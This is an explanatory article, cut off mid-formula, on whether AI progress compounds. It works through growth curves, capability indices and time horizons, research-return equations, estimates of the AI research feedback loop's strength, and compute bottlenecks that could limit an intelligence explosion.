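# Whether AI Progress Compounds, and What a Phase Transition in Task Automation Would Look Like

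## What would it mean for AI progress to compound, or to be linear?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) compounds if each improvement makes the next one easier or quicker to reach. It is linear, in the everyday sense, if improvements keep arriving at the same pace and each takes about as much effort as the one before. This difference now matters in practice because AI systems do some of the work of building better AI systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that revise their own outputs, adapt the software around them while in use, train on data they generate, or carry out AI research. Each of these is a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes an input to its later output.

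### Four patterns of growth

Suppose some quantity starts at 100 and reaches 150 after a year. What happens next depends on the pattern of growth.

| Pattern | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal additions (50 a year) | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
| Constant percentage (50% a year) | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 | 759 |
| Rising percentage (50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%) | 100 | 150 | 240 | 408 | 734 | 1,395 |
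| Slowing (each addition half the last) | 100 | 150 | 175 | 188 | 194 | 197 |

After two years the four quantities still lie between 175 and 240, and measurement noise could easily hide the differences between them, but by year five the differences are unmistakable.

Adding half the starting amount each year produces growth of 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 17% in the fifth. Economists who classify growth by its percentage rate therefore group equal additions with slowing growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this class sub-exponential, or "fizzling out". Growth at a constant percentage rate, like compound interest in a savings account, is exponential. They focus on a stronger pattern, self-sustaining acceleration, in which the percentage rate itself rises as the technology improves, with people, computing power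 and other outside inputs held fixed. Most of the argument about AI concerns this stronger claim rather than compounding in the savings-account sense.

If the percentage growth rate keeps rising, output may reach infinity by a particular date, or it may stay finite on every date even though the growth rate rises without limit. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones drew this distinction in 2019, and Cunningham (2026) quotes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Nobody expects literally infinite output, but the condition for it is informative. Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the time for one trip round the loop must shrink rapidly towards zero. If one generation of AI takes twelve months to build, the next six, the next three, and so on, infinitely many generations fit into 24 months. If the build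 time can't fall below some minimum, say a month for training, output no longer reaches infinity by a particular date, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

### Two measures of capability

The table needs a quantity that measures progress, and for AI such a quantity is hard to find. Researchers usually test a model (a trained AI system) on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score, and models reach the top of most benchmarks within months or a few years.

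The research group Epoch AI deals with this by stitching many benchmarks together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges scores from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two are three units apart. A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at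 once. Epoch AI has rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The scale has no maximum, and its zero point is arbitrary.

The index is a single number, so it misses some differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than it predicted on one that involves images.

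The other common measure, the time horizon, expresses capability in hours of human work. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and looked at how the models' success varied with task length, meaning the time a person needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version, which uses over a hundred software tasks and six runs per task. For each model, METR fits a curve of the chance of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every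 seven months since 2019.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The tasks are self-contained, automatically scored problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not cover every two-hour job. The human times are closer to those of a new contractor than of someone who knows the project. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

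### Straight lines and logarithmic scales

The ECI rises in a roughly straight line when plotted against time, while the time horizon curves upward. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, calls the two graphs "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

Taking the logarithm turns an exponential curve into a straight line. A time horizon that starts at 1 hour and doubles every year grows to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 hours, which bends steeply upward on an ordinary axis. Its base-2 logarithm, the number of doublings, is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which makes a straight line. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiplications, so a straight line on it means that the thing measured is growing exponentially.

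The ECI behaves much like a logarithmic scale. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to about four doublings, or tasks sixteen times as long. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation as time horizon = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58), where C_m is a model's score in the index's original units, and it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. People who call progress linear based on the ECI may therefore agree on all the data with people who call it exponential based on time horizons.

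Arguments about whether AI is accelerating are mostly about whether a trend bends upward on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is already a straight line. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took the logarithm of time horizons before fitting any curves, so an exponential curve on its graph would mean double-exponential growth in hours. It found a speed-up on three of four measures.

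Lewis thinks there is no fact, or none yet, about which axis is right. The spacing of ECI points comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose, and other curves can fit the scores just as well. Time horizons are also hard to read as a direct measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, that single upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so the exponential growth in horizons reflects how humans work more than how AI improves. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more favorable to time horizons. It cautions against trusting the shape of any curve drawn from a miscellaneous set of test questions,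 but counts METR's measure among those with fairly natural units.

Hours seem the better unit for estimating how much paid work AI could take over, because employers pay for hours, but they are a poor measure of how clever an AI is. Lewis's argument undermines the claim that AI capability grows linearly or exponentially when no unit is given. It does not affect claims about quantities that people count for their own sake, such as hours, dollars or computing operations.

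### Speed without a loop, and a loop without acceleration

Fast progress does not prove that AI is feeding its own improvement. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Equal yearly steps on the index therefore require a lab to multiply something every year, and labs have been doing that with nearly every input they have. Cunningham and colleagues collect the estimates:

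- Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010, on a 2024 estimate. Few figures exist for models trained since.
- Experiments take most of the rest of the computing budget. In 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs.
- Total staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Nobody outside knows how many were researchers.
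- Data matters too, both the text that models learn from and the practice problems used later in training, but labs publish almost nothing about what they spend on it.
- Algorithms have improved. The usual yardstick is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed to reach a given capability halves. Estimates run from about threefold to tenfold a year.

By rough arithmetic, more compute and better algorithms can account for the yearly gain in AI capability. Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain of the best models at 0.55 in their original units, and estimate that better algorithms alone would supply about 0.3. The remaining 0.25 is what a 4.5-fold rise in training compute yields at their estimated slope (0.168 × ln 4.5). The split is uncertain, since their range for the algorithmic part is 0.1 to 0.5. But neither part requires an AI system to have done any research, because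 growing budgets buy more chips and more researchers find more algorithms. Older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, also needed an ever larger research effort to sustain steady percentage growth for decades.

The converse mistake is to see a loop and infer acceleration. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote in the 2008 discussion under his post *Sustained Strong Recursion* that closing a loop is like replacing y = F(t), where progress depends on time, with dy/dt = F(y), where the speed of progress depends on the level already reached. The result depends on F. If F is flat, progress is linear. If F is proportional to y, growth is exponential. If a system four times as good makes improvements only twice as fast, each year's gain is larger than the last, but the percentage growth rate halves with every fourfold improvement. Yudkowsky's own example was an optimising compiler,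 a program that translates code into efficient machine instructions. It can rewrite itself to run faster, but the process then stops because the faster version finds no improvements that the old one missed.

According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Recursive Self Improvement*, a system that merely improves itself gets "a linear succession of improvements", whereas one that gets better at improving itself gains more from each step. But the remaining improvements may be getting harder at the same time, so whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 Interconnects essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but still expects progress to look "more linear than exponential", because human supervision, scarce computing power and the complexity of the work will reduce the gains. He does not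 specify which measure of progress would be linear. A straight line on the ECI would fit his forecast, but it would also mean exponentially lengthening time horizons.

### "Recursive self-improvement"

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and may have coined it, in writings of 2001 and 2008. According to a later summary of the 2008 post, he held that a process good at improving other processes should either stall or explode when applied to itself, and that steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. AI progress has been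 steady so far, but this is only weak evidence against him because people have helped to improve AI throughout.

The phrase now has at least three meanings, and a research note from METR groups people by how they use it. Some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use it to mean full autonomy, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Cunningham records that Clark has since used two of these meanings side by side: a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system builds its successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which the labs' productivity speeds up and the speed-up compounds. Ord applies the term very broadly, including to cases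 where humans still do almost all of the work.

One expert can say that recursive self-improvement is under way while another says that it has not begun, and both can be right because they mean different things by it. A lab could automate its research completely and still see progress slow if good ideas became scarce fast enough. Progress could also accelerate while people kept doing an essential part of the job. Good argues that machines designing machines would lead to an explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues object to that step. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, which they define in terms of algorithmic efficiency. Because that is a ratio of the compute required, it avoids much of the trouble with axes.

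### Two meanings of "60% of a task"

Full autonomy depends on how much of the work AI does, which is also ambiguous. One measure is the task share, the fraction of the work within a task that AI does, counted in human time saved. If a programming job takes a person ten hours, and having AI write part of the code cuts that to four, the task share is 60%. Another measure is the success rate. If a company gives AI a hundred whole jobs and sixty come back usable without correction, the success rate is 60%. A person still works on every job when the task share is 60%, whereas a 60% success rate means that sixty of the hundred jobs need no human work, provided someone can tell which sixty.

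Neither figure determines the other. For example, a model whose drafts always need one small correction has a success rate of zero but may have a task share of 90%.

Time horizons are based on average success rates, which can hide differences in reliability between tasks. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer would have to check all of the model's work unless they could recognise the reliable third in advance and hand those tasks over entirely.

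## Under what conditions does one improvement make the next one easier?

An improvement in technology makes later research easier by giving researchers better tools, but also harder by using up one of the easier ideas. Economists usually weigh the two effects with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, which explains why economic growth stayed roughly steady over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues build their model of AI progress on this equation.

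### A research team of fixed size

Let A stand for the level of the technology. For AI, A is usually algorithmic efficiency. By one simple measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because training a model to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, came to need 700 times less compute. If the research team stays the same size, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = c × A^φ

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant c depends on the size of the team, and the exponent φ (phi) describes how the speed depends on the level already reached. If φ is 0, the technology improves by the same amount in every period. If φ is 1, a technology that is twice as good improves twice as fast.

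Each doubling requires twice the gain of the one before it (from 100 to 200, then from 200 to 400), and research during it runs 2^φ times as fast, so it takes 2^(1−φ) times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three doubling times are as follows.

| φ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | Equal additions |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | Slowing percentage growth |
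| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Exponential |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | Accelerating |

With φ at 1.2, doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to about 93 months. Some factor outside the equation would have to slow growth before then.

Whether progress gets easier depends on whether you count fixed-size steps or doublings. Any φ above 0 makes the next fixed-size step quicker, but the next doubling is quicker only if φ is above 1, and self-sustaining acceleration requires quicker doublings. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that φ is below 1 when no other feedback loop is at work.

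### The return to research

Research effort, R, can also grow. Jones's equation then becomes

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1, because people who work on the same problems at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The percentage growth rate of A is now c × R^λ × A^(φ−1). It stays constant only if effort grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which happens when

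growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

This ratio is the return to research, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. If λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, the return is 2, so a field that doubles its effort every two years doubles its technology every year.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how automating AI research would create a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Chip design has long had a similar loop, since engineers design better computer chips with software that runs on earlier improved chips.

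In the simplest version, AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives dA/dt = c × A^(λ+φ). With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, the exponent is 1.5. Successive doublings then take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to about 41 months. With the same φ, a fixed human team took 12, 17, 24 and 34 months. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but the AI workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the difficulty. The combined exponent is above 1 exactly when the return to research is above 1.

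*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) gives a simple numerical example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one again needs 1.5 times as many, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all of them together fit into eight months. Because the number of AI researchers doubles each time, progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two per doubling, and slows down if it grows by more.

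Progress can still be very fast for a year if the return is below 1. Suppose software is doubling every month when AI takes over all of the research. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in a bit under a year. Forethought roughly estimates that the best AI systems now improve by the same amount each year, including what they gain from more and better chips. With a return of 3, the first doubling would take a month and the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

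### How large is the return?

Researchers can estimate the return while people still do most of the work by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. For algorithms in general, the median yearly gain in efficiency on large problems was 28%, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by around 7% a year, which gives a return of about 4. Eth and Davidson put little trust in this figure because programming jobs are a poor measure of research on algorithms. Estimates for single fields use better data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several of them and adds a new one.

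| What improved | Central estimate | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Language models, 2025 estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision, two 2025 estimates | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
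| Data needed for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | – | Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Forethought |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | – | Forethought |

Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, and most of the ranges include 1. Eth and Davidson then adjust for what such estimates leave out. Better training combines with improvements made after training, which might raise the return by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities, and not just more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4. They cut it to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year and may owe much of their success to it. Each adjustment is a judgement, and each is large enough to move the estimate from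 one side of 1 to the other.

### When AI does part of the research

People still do much of AI research, so doubling the efficiency of the algorithms does not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trace how better algorithms make AI more capable, how more capable AI adds to research effort, and how the added effort produces better algorithms.

Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The strength of the whole loop is the product of these elasticities. Suppose that algorithms 1% better make AI 0.5% more capable, and that AI 1% more capable speeds up research on algorithms by 0.6%. The loop's strength is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This adds to φ, the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. Percentage growth still slows if φ is 0.5, which makes the total 0.8, but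 accelerates if φ is 0.75, which makes it 1.05.

Written out in full, acceleration requires φ + λ × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1. Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ turns this into

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

When AI does all the research on fixed chips, the last two terms multiply to 1, so only the return matters.

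Cunningham and colleagues then set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort, counting both staff and computing power for experiments, each roughly tripled every year. For the last term, they measure capability with the ECI. Across models, the index rises by about 7 points when training compute triples, or about 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as tripling training compute.

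They cannot look up the middle term, so they solve for the value that makes the product 1. Because 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

In a year, algorithms triple in efficiency, which adds about 7 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, 7 points roughly triple it. With a return of 1, that is just enough to triple efficiency again. If each point adds less, people or chips from outside the loop have to make up the difference.

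Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per ECI point. Anthropic employees surveyed for the release of Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold uplift, meaning that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that there was roughly no uplift in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and count 16 ECI points from that model to Opus 4.8. Compounded over 16 points, a 9% gain per point produces a fourfold uplift, while 15% would produce about a ninefold one. At 9%, the product of the three terms is roughly 0.6, well below 1.

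### How far to trust the 9%

The authors call their calculation very rough, and the middle term is its weakest part. It rests on employees' impressions, which the authors think are very likely too high. It also mixes models, since the survey accompanied Mythos Preview while the 16 points run to Opus 4.8. Research also needs experiments, so a fourfold gain in what engineers produce means less than a fourfold gain in research. The likely inflation and the need for experiments both suggest that the true figure is below 9%.

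The estimated return to research could be too low or too high. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress go as high as tenfold. If effort still only tripled, tenfold progress would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per ECI point, which the 9% estimate would exceed. But effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would mean a lower return for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

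Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 the best measured of the three, but there is evidence that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, better algorithms and more compute are not interchangeable. The ECI is also a broad index, while the loop depends only on the capabilities useful for AI research, which could improve faster or slower than the index.

Their paper also provides the basis for a second estimate that does not use the survey. If a lab spends its budget sensibly, the response of research effort to capability should equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a number for the value of better models relative to more copies. In older data, that number is 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, a lab would then have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI at the upper value, and all of it at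 the lower one. Labs do not publish the share, but they probably still spend much less on running AI than on staff and experiments. This estimate also suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though its numbers come from much weaker models.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since those early models were hardly any use to researchers. An average over 16 points can hide such a trend. If productivity had risen by half over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain had come over the last eight, the rate would have gone from about 5% per point to about 13%.

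### More AI researchers, or better ones

The figure could rise if AI becomes able to do more kinds of research tasks. Jones's equation can't represent this because it measures research effort as a single quantity. As Tadepalli points out, the equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

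Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute yields on the tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. When the numbers of people and chips are fixed, self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone are not enough because the tasks left to people limit the overall pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce does not grow.

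The efficiency return is the 1.07 in the table above, found by dividing yearly growth in efficiency (0.92 in logarithms) by yearly growth in research staff (0.86). For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better algorithms. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

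Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli declines to call this figure a probability because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the runs. The growth rate of efficiency is also the input that matters most. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

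The capability estimate is probably more uncertain than its range suggests. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, but GPT-5 reliably succeeds at some two-hour tasks and reliably fails at others. It also treats METR's self-contained software problems as representative of all AI research. The efficiency estimate, the one almost exactly at the threshold, depends less on such assumptions.

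Tadepalli's result of near even odds doesn't conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6, because they estimate how strong the loop has been since early 2025, while Tadepalli works out where it would end up if AI kept taking over research tasks at the recent pace.

### Crossing the line without noticing

In an epidemic, the reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The outbreak grows if it is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

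reproduction number = gain passed on ÷ rate at which research gets harder

The gain an AI improvement passes on is the amount it could raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, multiplied by the fraction of that amount that survives testing, review and training and ends up in the next system. If an improvement could make research 4% more productive and the lab uses half of that, the gain passed on is 2%. If the improvement also makes further progress 1.6% harder, the reproduction number, which is the gain divided by the added difficulty, is 2 ÷ 1.6, or 1.25, so the next improvement is easier. The surviving fraction can be high even where people do much of the work, provided they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently, and it can be low for a highly autonomous system whose results keep failing review.

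If capability means the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the reproduction number equals Cunningham and colleagues' product of three terms, which is about 0.6 by their figures. Burtsev mainly adds a delay, since a better model cannot speed up research until the lab has finished it, tested it and put it to use.

This delay limits how fast progress can accelerate. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, progress can speed up by at most 20% every six months, or 44% a year, no matter how many researchers and chips the lab adds. With a delay of one month, the same reproduction number would allow roughly a ninefold increase in a year. Training accounts for much of the delay, and labs could shorten training. In Forethought's example, a lab whose algorithms become 30 times as efficient uses a factor of three to shorten its training runs and the remaining factor of ten to make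 its models stronger.

Near the threshold, acceleration is too slow to detect. Suppose research is getting harder at a rate of 50% a year, the reproduction number is 1.1, and gains take six months to feed back into research. By Burtsev's formula, the pace of progress then rises by about 4% a year. A lab that gained 10 points on an index this year would gain 10.4 next year, a difference too small to distinguish from benchmark noise. The loop would already sustain itself, however, and the acceleration would become easier to detect as research sped up or the delay shortened.

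Progress can also be fast when the reproduction number is below 1. In Burtsev's basic model, a lab that doubles its research effort uses up ideas twice as fast and makes gains twice as fast, so its reproduction number doesn't change. The slope of a benchmark graph is therefore a poor guide to whether the number is above 1. A better test is whether each gain in AI's research ability contributes more to the next one than the last gain did. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number rises slightly above 1 and then falls back below it as research gets harder, but the lead gained in the meantime remains.

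Gains can compound across several labs even when they would fade out at each lab alone. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so an improvement at either one leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large, then one 0.49 times as large, and so on toward zero. Now suppose each improvement also produces a gain 0.4 times as large at the other lab, through published papers, shared software or people who change jobs. The first round then yields 0.7 at the original lab and 0.4 at the other, for a total of 1.1, and the second round yields 1.21. With more labs, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects gives the factor by which the group's gains multiply per round.

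Burtsev simulated three labs that shared a lot and three secretive labs. The sharing labs all started below the line, while one of the secretive labs started exactly on it. The sharing labs put in 20% less effort, yet they went from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the secretive labs. These years are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and nobody has measured them. But the mechanism means that data from one company, like the Anthropic survey, might not show a feedback loop that runs through the whole industry.

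### The loop through money

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. In practice, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, data and researchers, and these improve AI further. Once the loop includes this spending, the amount of computing power depends on AI progress.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network in which research in one sector also makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning infinite output in the model, within six years. The simulation assumes full automation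 of software research and does not estimate when that might happen.

The strengths of the feedback loops add up, so together they can make progress compound even if each is too weak to do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that combines three loops: one through better algorithms, one in which revenue pays for training compute and data, and one in which revenue pays for research compute. If the algorithm loop had a strength of 0.6, as their rough figures suggest, the other two would need to supply 0.4 between them to reach the threshold of 1. The training loop can work even if algorithms never improve, since revenue can buy a larger training run for the same algorithms.

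Money can also pay for better chips. Forethought cites earlier estimates by Davidson that put the return to hardware research at about 7 historically, and at about 5 for the graphics processors used in AI from 2006 to 2022. Both may be too high, but they are well above most estimates for software. A loop through hardware would still run more slowly than one through software, because it requires building factories and data centres.

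So far, the economic loop is much stronger inside AI companies than in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI labs' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and they think the loop is plainly at work in these firms. But most of the labs' money still comes from investors, so spending depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn later. In the wider economy, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives surveyed said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

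## What could stop the feedback loop from compounding?

The feedback loop can weaken over time because a better model adds less to research once another necessary input runs short. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI can speed up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. In AI research, the likely bottlenecks are computing power, data, human judgement, and the parts of a system that AI can't yet improve.

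### Computing power for experiments

Researchers find out whether an idea works by training models with it, which takes chips. If AI supplies far more thinking but the number of chips stays the same, progress depends on whether better thinking can make up for scarce experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, a lab can make up for a shortage of compute with enough labour. If it is below 1, the shortage puts a ceiling on research. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and a lab's stock of chips is fixed:

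| Research labour, human or AI | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 10× | 4.3× | 1.8× |
| 1,000× | 266× | 2.0× |

In the right-hand column, AI researchers can at most double research effort, however many there are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that under that limit, progress on fixed chips could accelerate only if φ were above 1. But if φ were above 1, a human team of constant size would already be producing accelerating progress, and the evidence is against that.

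Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the labs bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute replace each other easily. But the best models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale needed far more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour can't replace experiments at all.

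Neither number deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute that year. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly off. Another way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89.

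Part of the disagreement is about how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. AI researchers could get around the shortage if they became steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small runs. They would have to keep improving, because a fixed level of skill would multiply the number of useful experiments only once. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Tadepalli's simulations, 49% of which accelerated, leave out this shortage, so they are too optimistic if experiments are hard to replace.

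### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Even a lab with plenty of compute for experiments may need larger final training runs to benefit from what it discovers. An earlier study estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much extra compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

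Most of the missing gain appeared only at larger scale. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced an older design called the LSTM and underlies today's language models. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, its advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance target. They extrapolate that the advantage was about 350-fold at 2023 levels of compute. The switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data together account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

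If an algorithm's advantage grows with the size of the training run, a lab that stops enlarging its runs stops collecting the gains. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

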